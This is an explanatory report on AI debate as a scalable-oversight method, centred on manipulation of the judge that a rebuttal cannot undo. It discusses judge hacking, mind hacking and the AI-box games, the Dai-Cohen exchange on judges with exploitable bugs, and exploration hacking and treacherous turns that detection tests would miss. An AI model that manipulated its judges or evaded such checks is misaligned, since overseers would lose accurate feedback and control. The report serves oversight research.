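# Manipulation of the judge in AI debate that rebuttal cannot undo

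## How AI debate works and what it assumes about the judge

AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue over a question, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It has since become one of the main proposals for scalable oversight, which means giving accurate feedback to a system whose work its overseers cannot check unaided. The word "debate" also refers to methods in which several models discuss a problem in turn and settle it by majority vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguish the two in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and this report covers only debate before a judge.

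The judge is the weakest participant, and the debaters learn only from the judge's verdict. This raises a worry about manipulation, meaning content that influences the verdict by means other than evidence or valid argument. An opponent can point out manipulation, but doing so may not cancel its effect on the judge, and most of the arguments for debate address other kinds of error.

### Why people cannot simply check the work

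Irving and colleagues sort tasks into three groups by how much a person can contribute. People can demonstrate the tasks in the first group. They cannot perform those in the second, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but they can recognise when a machine does them well. In the third group, they cannot tell good work from bad even after an explanation, because the explanation may contain a flaw too subtle to notice.

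Much of the work companies want from AI agents is of this last sort. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a developer might one day make that a debate-trained system is safe. The imagined system does AI research alone in a sealed datacentre for perhaps twelve hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. A reviewer who has only an afternoon cannot redo that work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes the more general point that even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the full output of an autonomous agent directly.

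Missed errors probably won't fall at random, which makes the problem worse. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, and Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training produces models that sound truthful. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly predicts that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

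Debate is meant to help a person judge an AI system's work by having a second, equally capable system look for mistakes in it. The person then has to judge a dispute about the work, which should be easier than judging the work directly.

### One debate, from question to reward

Suppose a town council wants to know whether its school's roof can carry solar panels. The records are three hundred pages of drawings, permits and inspection reports, and nobody on the council is an engineer. The council puts the question to two AI debaters, usually called Alice and Bob in the literature. Alice commits to yes and Bob to no, and then they take turns making short statements. Alice cites the original drawings, which rate the roof for far more than the weight of the panels. Bob replies that the panels would sit on the east wing, a later addition with lighter trusses. Alice produces a permit for strengthening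 the trusses. Bob answers that the permit covers only rooms 1 to 12, which are all in the old building. The judge checks one line of the permit and declares Bob the winner.

The full case for or against the panels is a tree of every possible argument, every reply to it, and every reply to those. The judge calculated no loads and saw only the one path the debate followed down that tree. Each debater had a reason to steer that path toward the other's weakest point. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on a huge number of possible continuations, but one game between strong players gives evidence about that move, and a novice can count the final score.

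The verdict then becomes a reward. In the 2018 design the game is zero-sum, so whatever raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by the same amount, and the two gain nothing by covering for each other. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers at Google DeepMind set this up for large language models. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses a model's verdicts in place of human ratings.) In their version, Alice writes a solution to a problem, and Bob is a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong. The judge is a weaker model that stays unchanged during training, and it votes eight times. Alice's reward *r* is her share of the votes, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

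Alice and Bob are usually the same model, trained through self-play. One set of weights plays both roles under different instructions, and training updates those weights using the results from both. As the model gets better at arguing, so does its opponent. Programs such as AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go and chess through self-play.

Debate is mainly a training method, and Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the model can answer directly without a debate. This makes the judge's decisions in training more important, because whatever won debates there then affects users with no opposing debater to rebut it.

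### Why a matched opponent is supposed to protect the judge

The proposal depends on a claim in the 2018 paper: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, a debater who lies against a competent opponent usually loses, so training pushes both debaters towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Honesty is then the equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense, meaning that neither debater can do better by switching to another strategy.

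The intuition behind it is reasonable. A lie has to fit with the other facts, the liar can't choose which of them the opponent will check, and each explanation the liar adds gives the opponent another claim to attack. In an example from the same paper, two debaters can see a picture and the judge cannot. One says that a certain spot is a cat's green eye. The other, who claims the picture shows a dog, explains the green as a blade of grass. But if it were grass, there should be more green just above or below the spot, and there isn't.

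Irving and colleagues also describe debate mathematically, replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm *H* that outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. If only Alice speaks, she needs an argument *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1, where *q* is the question. If Bob can reply once, she needs an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every possible reply *y*. Each further round adds another argument and reply. A fast judge working alone can settle only problems that have fast solutions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time.

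In principle, a weak judge can supervise debaters vastly stronger than itself. In the proof, however, the researcher can choose the judge *H* to suit the problem, which isn't possible with human judges. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that people may or may not be good enough judges for it to apply to them.

Debate depends on the two debaters being about equally capable. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell the judge lies that he cannot refute. If they are equally strong, Bob can find roughly whatever Alice can hide. Using the same weights for both makes them nearly equal automatically, apart from any advantage of speaking first or last. The judge can then be far weaker than both. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The jurors could not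 have done the experts' analysis, but they may be able to tell whose argument survives questioning.

The safeguard, as Michael and colleagues state it, is that a debater cannot get away with claims that the opponent can convincingly refute "in the eyes of the judge". The qualification matters because equal capability guarantees only that Bob can produce the refutation, and whether it convinces the judge depends on the judge.

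### Ignorance, obfuscation and manipulation

The council's judge could have gone wrong in several ways, one of which was ignorance. Before Bob spoke, the judge did not know that the east wing was newer than the rest, so Alice's drawings looked decisive. Debate handles this kind of failure best, and Bob corrected it by supplying the missing fact in one sentence.

Now suppose that Alice presents a structural calculation four hundred lines long. Its conclusion looks wrong to both debaters, but neither can find the faulty line. Bob can say that there is an error somewhere, but he cannot give the judge a specific line to check. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Making the debaters equally capable does not solve it, because if Alice cannot find the flaw, Bob cannot either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes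 different rules to address the problem. One debater breaks the argument into smaller claims, and the other only assigns each claim a probability. To win, the first debater must show where those probabilities are wrong, so a flaw that nobody can find counts against the side that built the argument. The paper's guarantee assumes that humans answer the final small questions correctly.

Manipulation is a different problem. Suppose Alice writes that this school's pupils sat through January in their coats because the last official hesitated, and that parents will remember who hesitated this time. Bob correctly replies that none of this bears on the trusses. The judge agrees with him but still leans a little further towards yes than before. Nothing is missing from the record and no step is too hard to follow. The residual influence is the part of the manipulation's effect that remains even though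 Bob identified it and answered it correctly.

In the notation above, a manipulation that rebuttal cannot undo is a message *x* in support of a false answer such that no reply *y* brings the verdict back to 0. Bob's skill lies in finding the best *y*, so it doesn't help when every *y* fails. Weaker manipulation matters too, because a push that decides only close debates still raises the win rate, which training rewards. The 2018 paper considered an extreme version called mind hacking, which means getting a person to do or believe something dangerous through text alone. It argued that the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt.

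These categories overlap somewhat. Cold classrooms are evidence about whether to spend the money on heating, but not about whether the roof will hold. People also tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A judge who starts with a false belief looks like a case of ignorance, but if the belief survives good evidence and a debater has learned to exploit it, the case is closer to manipulation. What follows covers only manipulation, which neither more facts nor better rules for long arguments will fix.

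Buhl and colleagues' safety argument allows for some mistakes by judges. Random mistakes should average out over many rounds of training because they favour neither side. They worry about systematic errors, "for example due to claims playing on human biases or emotions", because training then rewards the same move every time. They expect moral and emotional bias to be rarer on technical questions about AI research than on other questions. This seems right, although deadlines and concern for reputation may still affect a judge's decisions on technical questions. They also expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of their case to establish.

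### The worst message a debater could send

A natural way to test whether a judge is good enough is to show people a sample of debates and count how often they choose correctly. Computer security has a long tradition of distrusting such tests. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) contrasts good engineering, which considers how to make things work, with a habit of asking how things "can be made to fail". He gives the example of a toy company that mails live ants to children who own its ant farms. His friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, but Schneier noticed that the company would send a tube of ants to anyone he named.

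*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, uses numbers to show how an adversary may find a flaw that random testing would miss. A program that reads one kilobyte of input can receive about 10^2400 different inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, someone trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an adversary who understands the program may still find one. A kilobyte is around 170 words of English, about the length of one statement in a debate.

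In the dialogue, the danger comes from optimisation, meaning any process that selects for particular outcomes, and does not require malice. Debate training is such a process because it tries many messages on the judge and reinforces the ones that win. A message that no ordinary speaker would think of can become routine if it works, so the average message is a poor guide to the danger.

One could reasonably object that the standard is impossible, since no human judge can withstand every possible string of words, and that training does not search all of them. Buhl and colleagues accept some errors, provided they are rare and the system is used where a few mistakes cannot do much harm. Whether errors are rare depends on which questions are counted. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes the questions people normally meet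 from those that trained debaters lead them to. A judge who errs on one ordinary question in a thousand may err on most of the questions in a debate if the debaters have learned which ones cause errors. The relevant worst case is therefore the worst message among those that training can reach, which are fewer than all possible messages. Nobody can measure that worst case by sampling ordinary arguments.

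Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for when a debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, usually because training has taught it to. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) credit the term to Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, and others have since seen the behaviour in trained critics. The term covers more than manipulation in the everyday sense. If a judge favours long answers, for example, padding is judge hacking even though it doesn't play on anyone's feelings. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that an experiment with fixed, assigned claims, like their own, tests average-case robustness but not worst-case robustness.

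To find out what the opponent contributes, experimenters compare debate with a condition that has no opponent, usually consultancy, which Michael and colleagues devised. In consultancy, a single AI or human expert argues for one answer, assigned at random so that it is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues let the consultant write twice as much per round as a single debater, so that judges in both conditions read similar amounts. They chose this set-up to represent a bad case of ordinary training on human ratings, where one persuasive system faces one rater and no opponent rebuts it.

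Comparing a manipulative consultant, who faces no opponent, with a debater who uses the same tactic shows how much rebuttal reduces the tactic's effect on the judge. Measuring the influence that remains also requires a debate on the same question in which both sides argue fairly, because a judge who errs after a manipulative debate might have erred after a fair one too.

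## The 2018 defence against "mind hacking" and the objection of 2019

Irving and colleagues briefly address mind hacking in their 2018 paper as one of several reasons debate might fail. They grant that a sufficiently strong misaligned AI may be able to talk a person into something dangerous, but they think one short sentence is unlikely to be enough. If the designers keep every statement short, Alice will need several turns to hack the judge, and Bob, who speaks between them, can win by pointing out what she is doing. They add that the first successful hacks may be detectable without harm, for instance because a debater learning the trick starts to win whenever it plays first.

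The defence assumes that short messages are weak, that Bob can recognise an attempt at manipulation, that pointing out the attempt defeats it, and that early successes show up before they do damage. It depends most on the third assumption, which the paper does not argue for.

### The AI-box games

The paper's source for the danger is a 2002 web page by Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, about a role-playing game called the AI-box experiment. Some people had proposed keeping an advanced AI in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, until they were sure it was safe. Yudkowsky thought the AI would persuade someone to release it. In the game, one player plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper who alone can let it out. They type to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player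 may lie and manipulate but may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase does not count.

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He offered Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept the AI in, but both let it out. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* quotes Yudkowsky on three later games, of which he won the first and lost the other two. Others have repeated the game, including Tuxedage, who describes winning once in each role in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. The players usually keep the conversations secret, so nobody can check what worked, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" on his page.

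The games resemble consultancy more than debate, since there is no second debater to answer the AI. They still bear on the 2018 defence, because the gatekeepers knew before the first message that the other player would try to manipulate them. They already had the general warning that Bob would give, and some of them gave in anyway. They didn't have a reply to each particular move, and we can't tell how much such replies would have helped from a handful of games with no record of the moves.

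### Short statements and small pushes

Yudkowsky later proposed a harder version in which the AI gets one sentence, after which the gatekeeper may end the game by declaring the AI destroyed. In the LessWrong thread *AI box*, contributors tried opening lines that included pleas for life, a warning that Google had already built a hostile AI, and a joke meant to leave the gatekeeper laughing too hard to type. Those playing the gatekeeper immediately rejected many of them, but one hesitated over an AI that used its sentence to give useful advice. The lines are weak evidence because amateurs wrote them for fun, but they fit the guess that a single sentence rarely achieves anything drastic.

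Alice needs much less than that. She wants a verdict about a roof, and in a close debate it is enough to influence the judge slightly. Small effects also add up. If each of ten statements multiplies the odds in favour of the false answer by 1.25, together they multiply the odds by about 9, though no single statement would look like an attack. Short statements give Bob more chances to reply, but they reduce the total effect only if his replies undo some of the effect of each statement.

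A length limit also restricts Bob. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses simplified debates mathematically. In one of them, a dishonest debater raises an unlikely problem in a single turn. The honest debater needs several turns to explain it away, and the judge may run out of patience first. An accusation of manipulation could easily fail for the same reason, because explaining why a remark about what parents will remember is irrelevant takes more words than the remark itself. Later debate training imposed word limits, so this trade-off has come up in practice.

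Tuxedage doubts that any easy trigger works on everyone, but allows that a difficult one could be fitted to a particular person. This is fairly reassuring for human judges, since a debater in training would meet many of them. It is less reassuring where a single unchanging model judges every debate, because a trigger that works only on that model would work every time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such a judge in the debate training they reported in 2026.

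### Recognising an attempt and naming it

Bob is well placed to recognise a deliberate attempt to manipulate the judge, because he is usually a copy of Alice and knows the same tricks. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

Manipulation need not be intentional, however, because training reinforces whatever won. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which is about AI systems doing safety research, warns that errors by AI agents are likely to look unlike human mistakes, and that systems that share weights and training data may produce more correlated work than different people would. Both concerns also apply to debate, where a copy of Alice might read her appeal as ordinary good writing. This may matter less than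 it seems to, because Bob doesn't have to understand a trick to oppose it. Training will teach him to object to a certain kind of sentence if objecting wins debates, though that depends on the judge.

The judge could respond to a fair accusation by discounting Alice's message, so that it no longer affects their view of the roof, or by punishing Alice for it, whatever they now think of the roof. Irving and colleagues recommend punishment. They would instruct judges to penalise misleading behaviour once the other debater has exposed it, even if the debate then fails to settle the original question. The judge's feelings then don't have to change, but the judge must vote against an answer that may still seem right. Irving and colleagues worry about a similar problem when a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading.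 The judge may be tempted to go on believing the convincing one.

Punishment also gives debaters a reason to make accusations, including false ones, so the judge has to decide whether an accusation is fair. Kovařík and Carey consider holding a second debate on that question, but warn that the second debate may sometimes be harder to judge than the original.

### Catching the first successes

A debater that always won when it spoke first would stand out in the training record. Irving and colleagues also suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement, because a debate has not worked if every new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end. Kovařík and Carey derive a related test for their simplified debates. If swapping the order of speakers changes the judge's final belief by δ, the worst-case error is at least δ/2.

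These tests would miss a manipulation that works equally well for either debater. In self-play both copies learn it, so neither starts to win unusually often. The verdicts follow the evidence less closely, but nobody can detect this without already knowing the right answers.

The tests would also miss a treacherous turn, in which a misaligned system behaves well until it can defect successfully. Irving and colleagues say that early detection does not help if the first successful hack frees the agent. Buhl and colleagues worry about a related behaviour called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a highly rewarded strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. They have ideas for ruling this out but know of no robust method yet. Their safety argument also covers only low-stakes settings, so it would not cover a hack that frees the system.

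Irving and colleagues also worry that their defence may depend on the debaters staying honest throughout training. Debate might instead be safe because it corrects even a sudden large defection, but they suspect that a system relying on unbroken honesty would not survive one. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe how both debaters could learn to be honest and forget how to point out lies, after which one could return to lying and win for a while. A debater would need regular practice against manipulation to stay good at exposing it, so some manipulation would have to continue during training.

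### The exchange under Cohen's post

An objection to the defence came in 2019, in the comments under a post by the AI researcher Michael Cohen. The post, originally titled "Asymptotically Benign AGI" and now called *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, describes an AI that works in a sealed room with a human operator, who rewards its answers. Opening the door ends the episode, so the AI has nothing to gain from power outside the room. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, pointed out that the AI would still have a reason to hack the operator's mind and collect the maximum reward. Cohen proposed asking the AI how to build a safe AI without such limits and then, in the next episode, why that plan would fail. Dai asked how this would prevent mind hacking. Cohen also suggested adding a second AI with the opposite reward, as in debate. Dai at first could not see how that would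 work in Cohen's set-up, and later raised a problem with debate itself.

Dai wrote that a debater A who is about to lose can claim that B is hacking the judge's mind and that the judge must not read anything more from B. If the judge asks A to explain, A's explanation may itself contain a hack. If the judge asks B to respond and the accusation is true, the judge is exposed to B's hack.

Cohen proposed that when A makes this demand, the judge stops reading B and A wins with a probability of 25%. A debater with a better chance of winning than that would then have no reason to make a false accusation, but one with a worse chance still would. Dai objected that this rule rewards hacking. If B really is hacking the judge and A exposes it, B still wins 75% of the time, so the debate could become a race to hack the judge first.

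Cohen then relied on what he took to be the 2018 paper's main claim, that it is harder to mystify a judge than to pierce through someone else's mystification. If this is true, the judge can keep reading both sides and require A to show in words what is wrong with B's statements, and B loses if A succeeds. Dai replied that this assumption rules out a large class of possible weaknesses in the judge. If the judge had the equivalent of a buffer overflow bug in a network stack, A could not stop B's attack with words while the judge kept listening. Dai found no argument for the assumption in the paper and asked how anyone could verify it. Cohen had little to add and wondered whether Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors, was more confident.

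Cohen's version is also stronger than the paper's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A refutation replaces a false statement with a true one, but mystification can consist entirely of true statements. For example, it may be true that the pupils in the council's school sat through January in their coats.

Dai worried less about hypnosis than about an AI talking the operator into a view of the world that called for generous rewards, or giving answers that merely felt extremely insightful. He thought it more than 90% likely that something of this kind would be the AI's best strategy if it could write at enough length over enough exchanges. He thought that limiting how much the AI could write and how many exchanges it had might make the system safer, so he and the 2018 paper largely agree on short statements.

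They disagree more about learning from early failures. Cohen had proposed that a second operator watch the first for signs of hypnosis, and that the designers improve the set-up after each failure. Dai answered that repeated fixes are riskier than abandoning the design after the first hack, because each fix blocks a form of hacking that somebody noticed and the AI then finds another, which may be catastrophic.

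The two of them also discussed putting a debate's judge in a sealed room. *The "AI Debate" Debate* (2020) develops this idea by ending the debate when the moderator leaves the room, so the debaters gain nothing by persuading the moderator to do something outside. This would remove one motive for mind hacking in the 2018 sense, but it would not make the verdict inside the room any more reliable.

### A judge with a bug

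A buffer overflow is a common programming error in which a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an incoming message but doesn't check the message's length. A message that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, which may hold information about what the program should do next. An attacker who chooses the extra text carefully can make the machine run the attacker's instructions. If the bug is in the network stack, the software that handles incoming network data, the attack can work as soon as the machine receives the message. A second message warning about the first is useless, because the machine reading it is already running the attacker's instructions.

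With such a judge, the verdict no longer depends on Bob's reply, however well he understands and describes the attack.

The analogy is loose when the judge is a person. Nobody has demonstrated a text that takes over a human reader in this way. People can delay a decision until the next day or discuss it with a friend, and a message that moves one person may not affect another. An overflow also tends to give an attacker either full control or none, whereas influence on people comes in degrees. The analogy is closer when the judge is a language model, because every copy has the same weaknesses and instructions hidden in the text under review can change what the model does. For human judges, Dai's example shows only that the assumption could fail. But the objection to debate doesn't depend on a complete takeover, since a small residual influence can also decide a verdict.

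Kovařík and Carey made a similar distinction in the same year. A mathematical model can include judges who are imperfect in predictable ways, for example because they have the wrong prior beliefs. The simplified model doesn't cover a debater who finds a "bug" in the human judge or uses bribery or coercion. The debater doesn't need to be able to pay the bribe or carry out the threat, as long as the judge believes it can.

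Rebuttal should help here, because "she cannot pay you" is a factual claim that Bob may be able to support. But it may not help enough. A judge who thinks a threat against their family is 99% likely to be empty might still give in, since the judge loses very little by conceding one debate about a roof.

Ordinary lies are easier to deal with. Kovařík and Carey leave them out of their analysis because an opponent can point out a lie, and the judge can then test the claim and penalise the liar. The council's judge can check a claim about the trusses against the permit, but has no similar way to find out whether sympathy for the cold pupils is still affecting the verdict.

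### How much a rebuttal has to remove

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when residual influence changes the verdict. It uses a result from Kovařík and Carey about debates where the pieces of evidence are independent of each other. If the judge's belief is written in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true), each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to it.

Let the evidence favour the truth by *e*, and let the manipulation favour the falsehood by *m*. An ideal judge would give the manipulation no weight. A real judge gives it some, and Bob's rebuttal removes a share *r* of it. (Here *r* is not a debater's reward, as it was earlier.) If the judge starts with even odds, the final log-odds of the truth are

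*e* − (1 − *r*)*m*.

The falsehood wins when (1 − *r*)*m* is greater than *e*. Suppose the evidence favours the truth by 4 to 1 and the manipulation favours the falsehood by 9 to 1. With natural logarithms, *e* is about 1.39 and *m* about 2.20. If the rebuttal removes all the manipulation, the judge is 80% confident in the truth. If it removes half, the odds are 4 to 3 and confidence falls to 57%. With no effective rebuttal, the odds are 4 to 9 and confidence is 31%. The break-even value is *r* = 1 − *e*/*m*, or about 0.37 here.

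So the rebuttal doesn't have to be perfect, which supports the 2018 defence. Bob wins this debate even though more than half of the manipulation's effect remains. If a single decisive document favoured the truth by 1,000 to 1, only an extraordinary manipulation could overturn it. The danger is greatest when the evidence a judge can take in is modest, as it often is for questions that need debate.

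Irving and colleagues point to an incentive that makes such attempts more likely. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large fight, because losing by a wide margin is no worse than losing by a narrow one. Likewise, if only the verdict counts, a debater who is losing on the evidence has little to lose by trying to mislead the judge. They suggest that judges could award scores between −1 and 1, so that debaters are penalised for gambles that usually backfire.

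The model leaves a lot out. It treats manipulation as a separate quantity, but a manipulative message may also change how much weight the judge gives to the evidence. It also adds everything up regardless of order. A test that swaps the speakers would not detect a manipulation whose effect did not depend on order.

### Stronger debaters, same judge

Equal capability is supposed to protect the judge no matter how strong the debaters become. In the model, greater strength can increase *e*, *m* or both, and the result depends on which of them increase. The table represents stronger debaters by squaring the odds.

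| Evidence for the truth | Manipulation for the falsehood | Belief in the truth, *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0 | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 80% | 57% | 31% | 0.37 |
| 16 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 94% | 64% | 16% | 0.37 |
| 4 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 80% | 31% | 5% | 0.68 |
| 16 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 94% | 84% | 64% | none needed |

If evidence and manipulation grow at the same rate, the break-even value doesn't change, but judges above it become more accurate and judges below it become less accurate. If the debaters have already presented all the evidence the judge can follow while their manipulation keeps improving, the rebuttal has to remove 68% of the manipulation instead of 37%. Debate works best when the debaters' extra strength goes mainly into finding better evidence, because the truth can then win without any rebuttal of the manipulation.

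A more capable Bob may also increase *r* for a while by explaining more clearly what Alice is doing. But once the judge has understood and accepted the explanation, more skill adds little, because any influence Alice still has is due to the judge's own traits, which a smarter Bob doesn't change. Psychologists and legal researchers have measured how well correction works on people and found that some influence often remains.

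The experiment in the 2018 paper contains a small example that involves no emotion. The judge was an image classifier that tried to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With six randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters then took turns revealing real pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit fixed in advance. Both used the same search method, with 10,000 simulated continuations per move. Accuracy rose to 88.9%.

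With random pixels, the judge's errors were spread over many digits, but the lies that still succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9. The judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only nonzero pixels. If black pixels had been allowed, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a black spot where an 8 would be white. If they are right, a stronger honest debater would not have fixed the problem, because the rules prohibited the reply it needed.

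A judge's own knowledge may also affect *r*. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding with human evaluators. They conclude that the methods probably succeeded partly because the evaluators knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so if the same knowledge helps people recover from a manipulation, *r* could fall as the debaters get stronger.

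In a later proposal, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving describes a debate in which Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob can overrule the judge on some questions. Bob chooses a rule that picks out those questions, and he supplies the answers himself. For instance, he might decide that this judge cannot be trusted on anything to do with cold children. The rule may cover at most a fraction ε of all questions. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on that fraction of questions.

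Where it applies, this gets around the buffer overflow because Bob does not have to persuade the judge. But it relies on the judge's errors being rare enough, and Dai asked in the comments how an experiment could establish ε when nobody knows the right answers. Irving replied that for some questions, a larger team with more time can provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it slightly, though Irving did not think this option was very good. The mathematics also assumes that each answer depends only on the question asked. A judge still influenced by an appeal from an earlier question would violate that assumption, though using a fresh judge for each question might help.

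### If the honest debater manipulates too

Bob could also answer Alice's manipulation with his own. When Alice describes pupils sitting in their coats, he could describe the same pupils under a collapsed roof. In the model, this adds a second manipulation that favours the true answer. If the two are equally strong, they cancel and the evidence decides. AI systems do seem able to persuade people in either direction. Clark, in *Import AI 414*, reports a 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans at leading people to both correct and false answers.

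The appeals have to cancel fairly exactly, though. If Alice's appeal shifts the judge's odds by 100 to 1 towards her false answer and Bob's shifts them by 20 to 1 towards the truth, evidence of 4 to 1 for the truth leaves the judge only 44% confident in it. Equal skill doesn't guarantee equal appeals, because the debaters have different material to work with. A judge who already wants the solar panels is easier to push towards yes. And the collapsed roof would be just as vivid if the roof were sound and Bob were defending the false answer, so its vividness doesn't help the judge work out which case this is.

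Some ways of influencing a judge's state of mind are less objectionable. Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to try to affect judges' bias towards what they already believe, and note that this would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify. Bob might ask the judge to slow down, or to consider how the same permit would look to someone who opposed the panels. Both requests are fair because they make the judge more sensitive to the evidence, whichever side it favours.

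The collapsed roof also causes a problem in training. Every debate that Bob wins with it reinforces manipulation, and in self-play the same model will play Alice in the next debate. Even if the appeals cancelled out and every verdict was right, the developer would end up with a model that had practised manipulating people in both roles.

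## Jurors and judges told to disregard what they have seen

In the model above, the verdict often depends on *r*, the share of a manipulation's effect that a rebuttal removes. Theory doesn't supply a value for *r*, but trials offer a rough way to estimate one. When a witness mentions something that the rules of evidence forbid, such as a defendant's old conviction, the judge can tell the jurors to disregard it. Appeal courts generally presume that this instruction works. Many lawyers have doubted it, including the US Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson, who in 1949 called the idea "unmitigated fiction".

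Psychologists test these instructions on mock jurors, volunteers who judge an invented trial. Everyone gets the same admissible evidence, and some people also get the forbidden item, with or without an instruction to disregard it. If the instruction works fully, people told to disregard the item should convict as often as people who never received it. The most useful experiments also include people who hear the judge admit the item, so researchers can measure how much of the item's effect the instruction removed.

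### How much an instruction removes

Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers ran such an experiment in 1997, which Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski describe in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005). College students read about a man charged, on weak evidence, with murdering his estranged wife and a neighbour. With no further evidence, 24% convicted. Other students also learned of a wiretap in which the man incriminated himself. When the judge admitted the tape, 79% convicted. When the judge excluded it because the police had no warrant, 55% still convicted. When the judge excluded it because nobody could make out the words, 24% convicted, the same as with no tape.

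In log-odds, the warrant instruction removed about 45% of the tape's effect, and the inaudibility instruction removed all of it. The tape had multiplied the odds of conviction by about 12. A manipulation that strong, set against honest evidence of 4 to 1, would lose only if the rebuttal removed at least 44% of it, so an instruction like the warrant one would be just good enough. (This is rough, since a conviction rate in a group is not one person's degree of belief.)

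Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) pooled 48 studies, with 175 tests and 8,474 participants, in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favoured, and instructions to disregard it did not eliminate the effect for either side's evidence. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes them calling the remaining effect small but "quite robust". For prosecution evidence, instructions worked less well when the judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally, which fits the wiretap result.

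Individual results vary widely around the average. In the experiments that Wistrich and colleagues review, instructions sometimes worked completely and sometimes did nothing. In some cases jurors overcorrected, favouring the objecting party more than they would have if they had never heard the evidence. In others the instruction backfired. The classic example is a 1959 report on thirty mock juries in a car accident case. Juries awarded $33,000 on average when they heard that the driver had no insurance, $37,000 when they heard that he had some, and $46,000 when they heard that he had some and the judge told them to disregard it. With only about ten juries per version, chance could explain much of the difference, and later attempts to find the effect have had mixed results.

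Steblay and colleagues report that when one side contests evidence and the judge admits it, the evidence has a significant impact on verdicts because the dispute emphasizes it. If the same holds in AI debate, Bob could be worse off making an accusation of manipulation that the judge rejects than keeping quiet.

The legal scholar Sklansky (2013) thinks such instructions probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than in others. Most of the numbers are compatible with this view. A defendant who faces a 55% chance of conviction instead of 24% has good reason to call the instruction a failure, but the instruction still removed nearly half of a very large effect.

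### Two recent surprises

Lawyers have long treated a defendant's criminal record as a standard example of prejudicial evidence. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) expected it to bias people strongly and planned to compare remedies. In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* they describe five preregistered rounds of an online experiment in which 1,432 Americans listened to the evidence in a theft case. The researchers varied whether a co-worker or a police officer mentioned the defendant's past, how similar the earlier crime was, and whether he had been convicted or only suspected. None of these versions significantly increased guilty verdicts. When the researchers switched to an unauthorised wiretap, they immediately found a strong effect.

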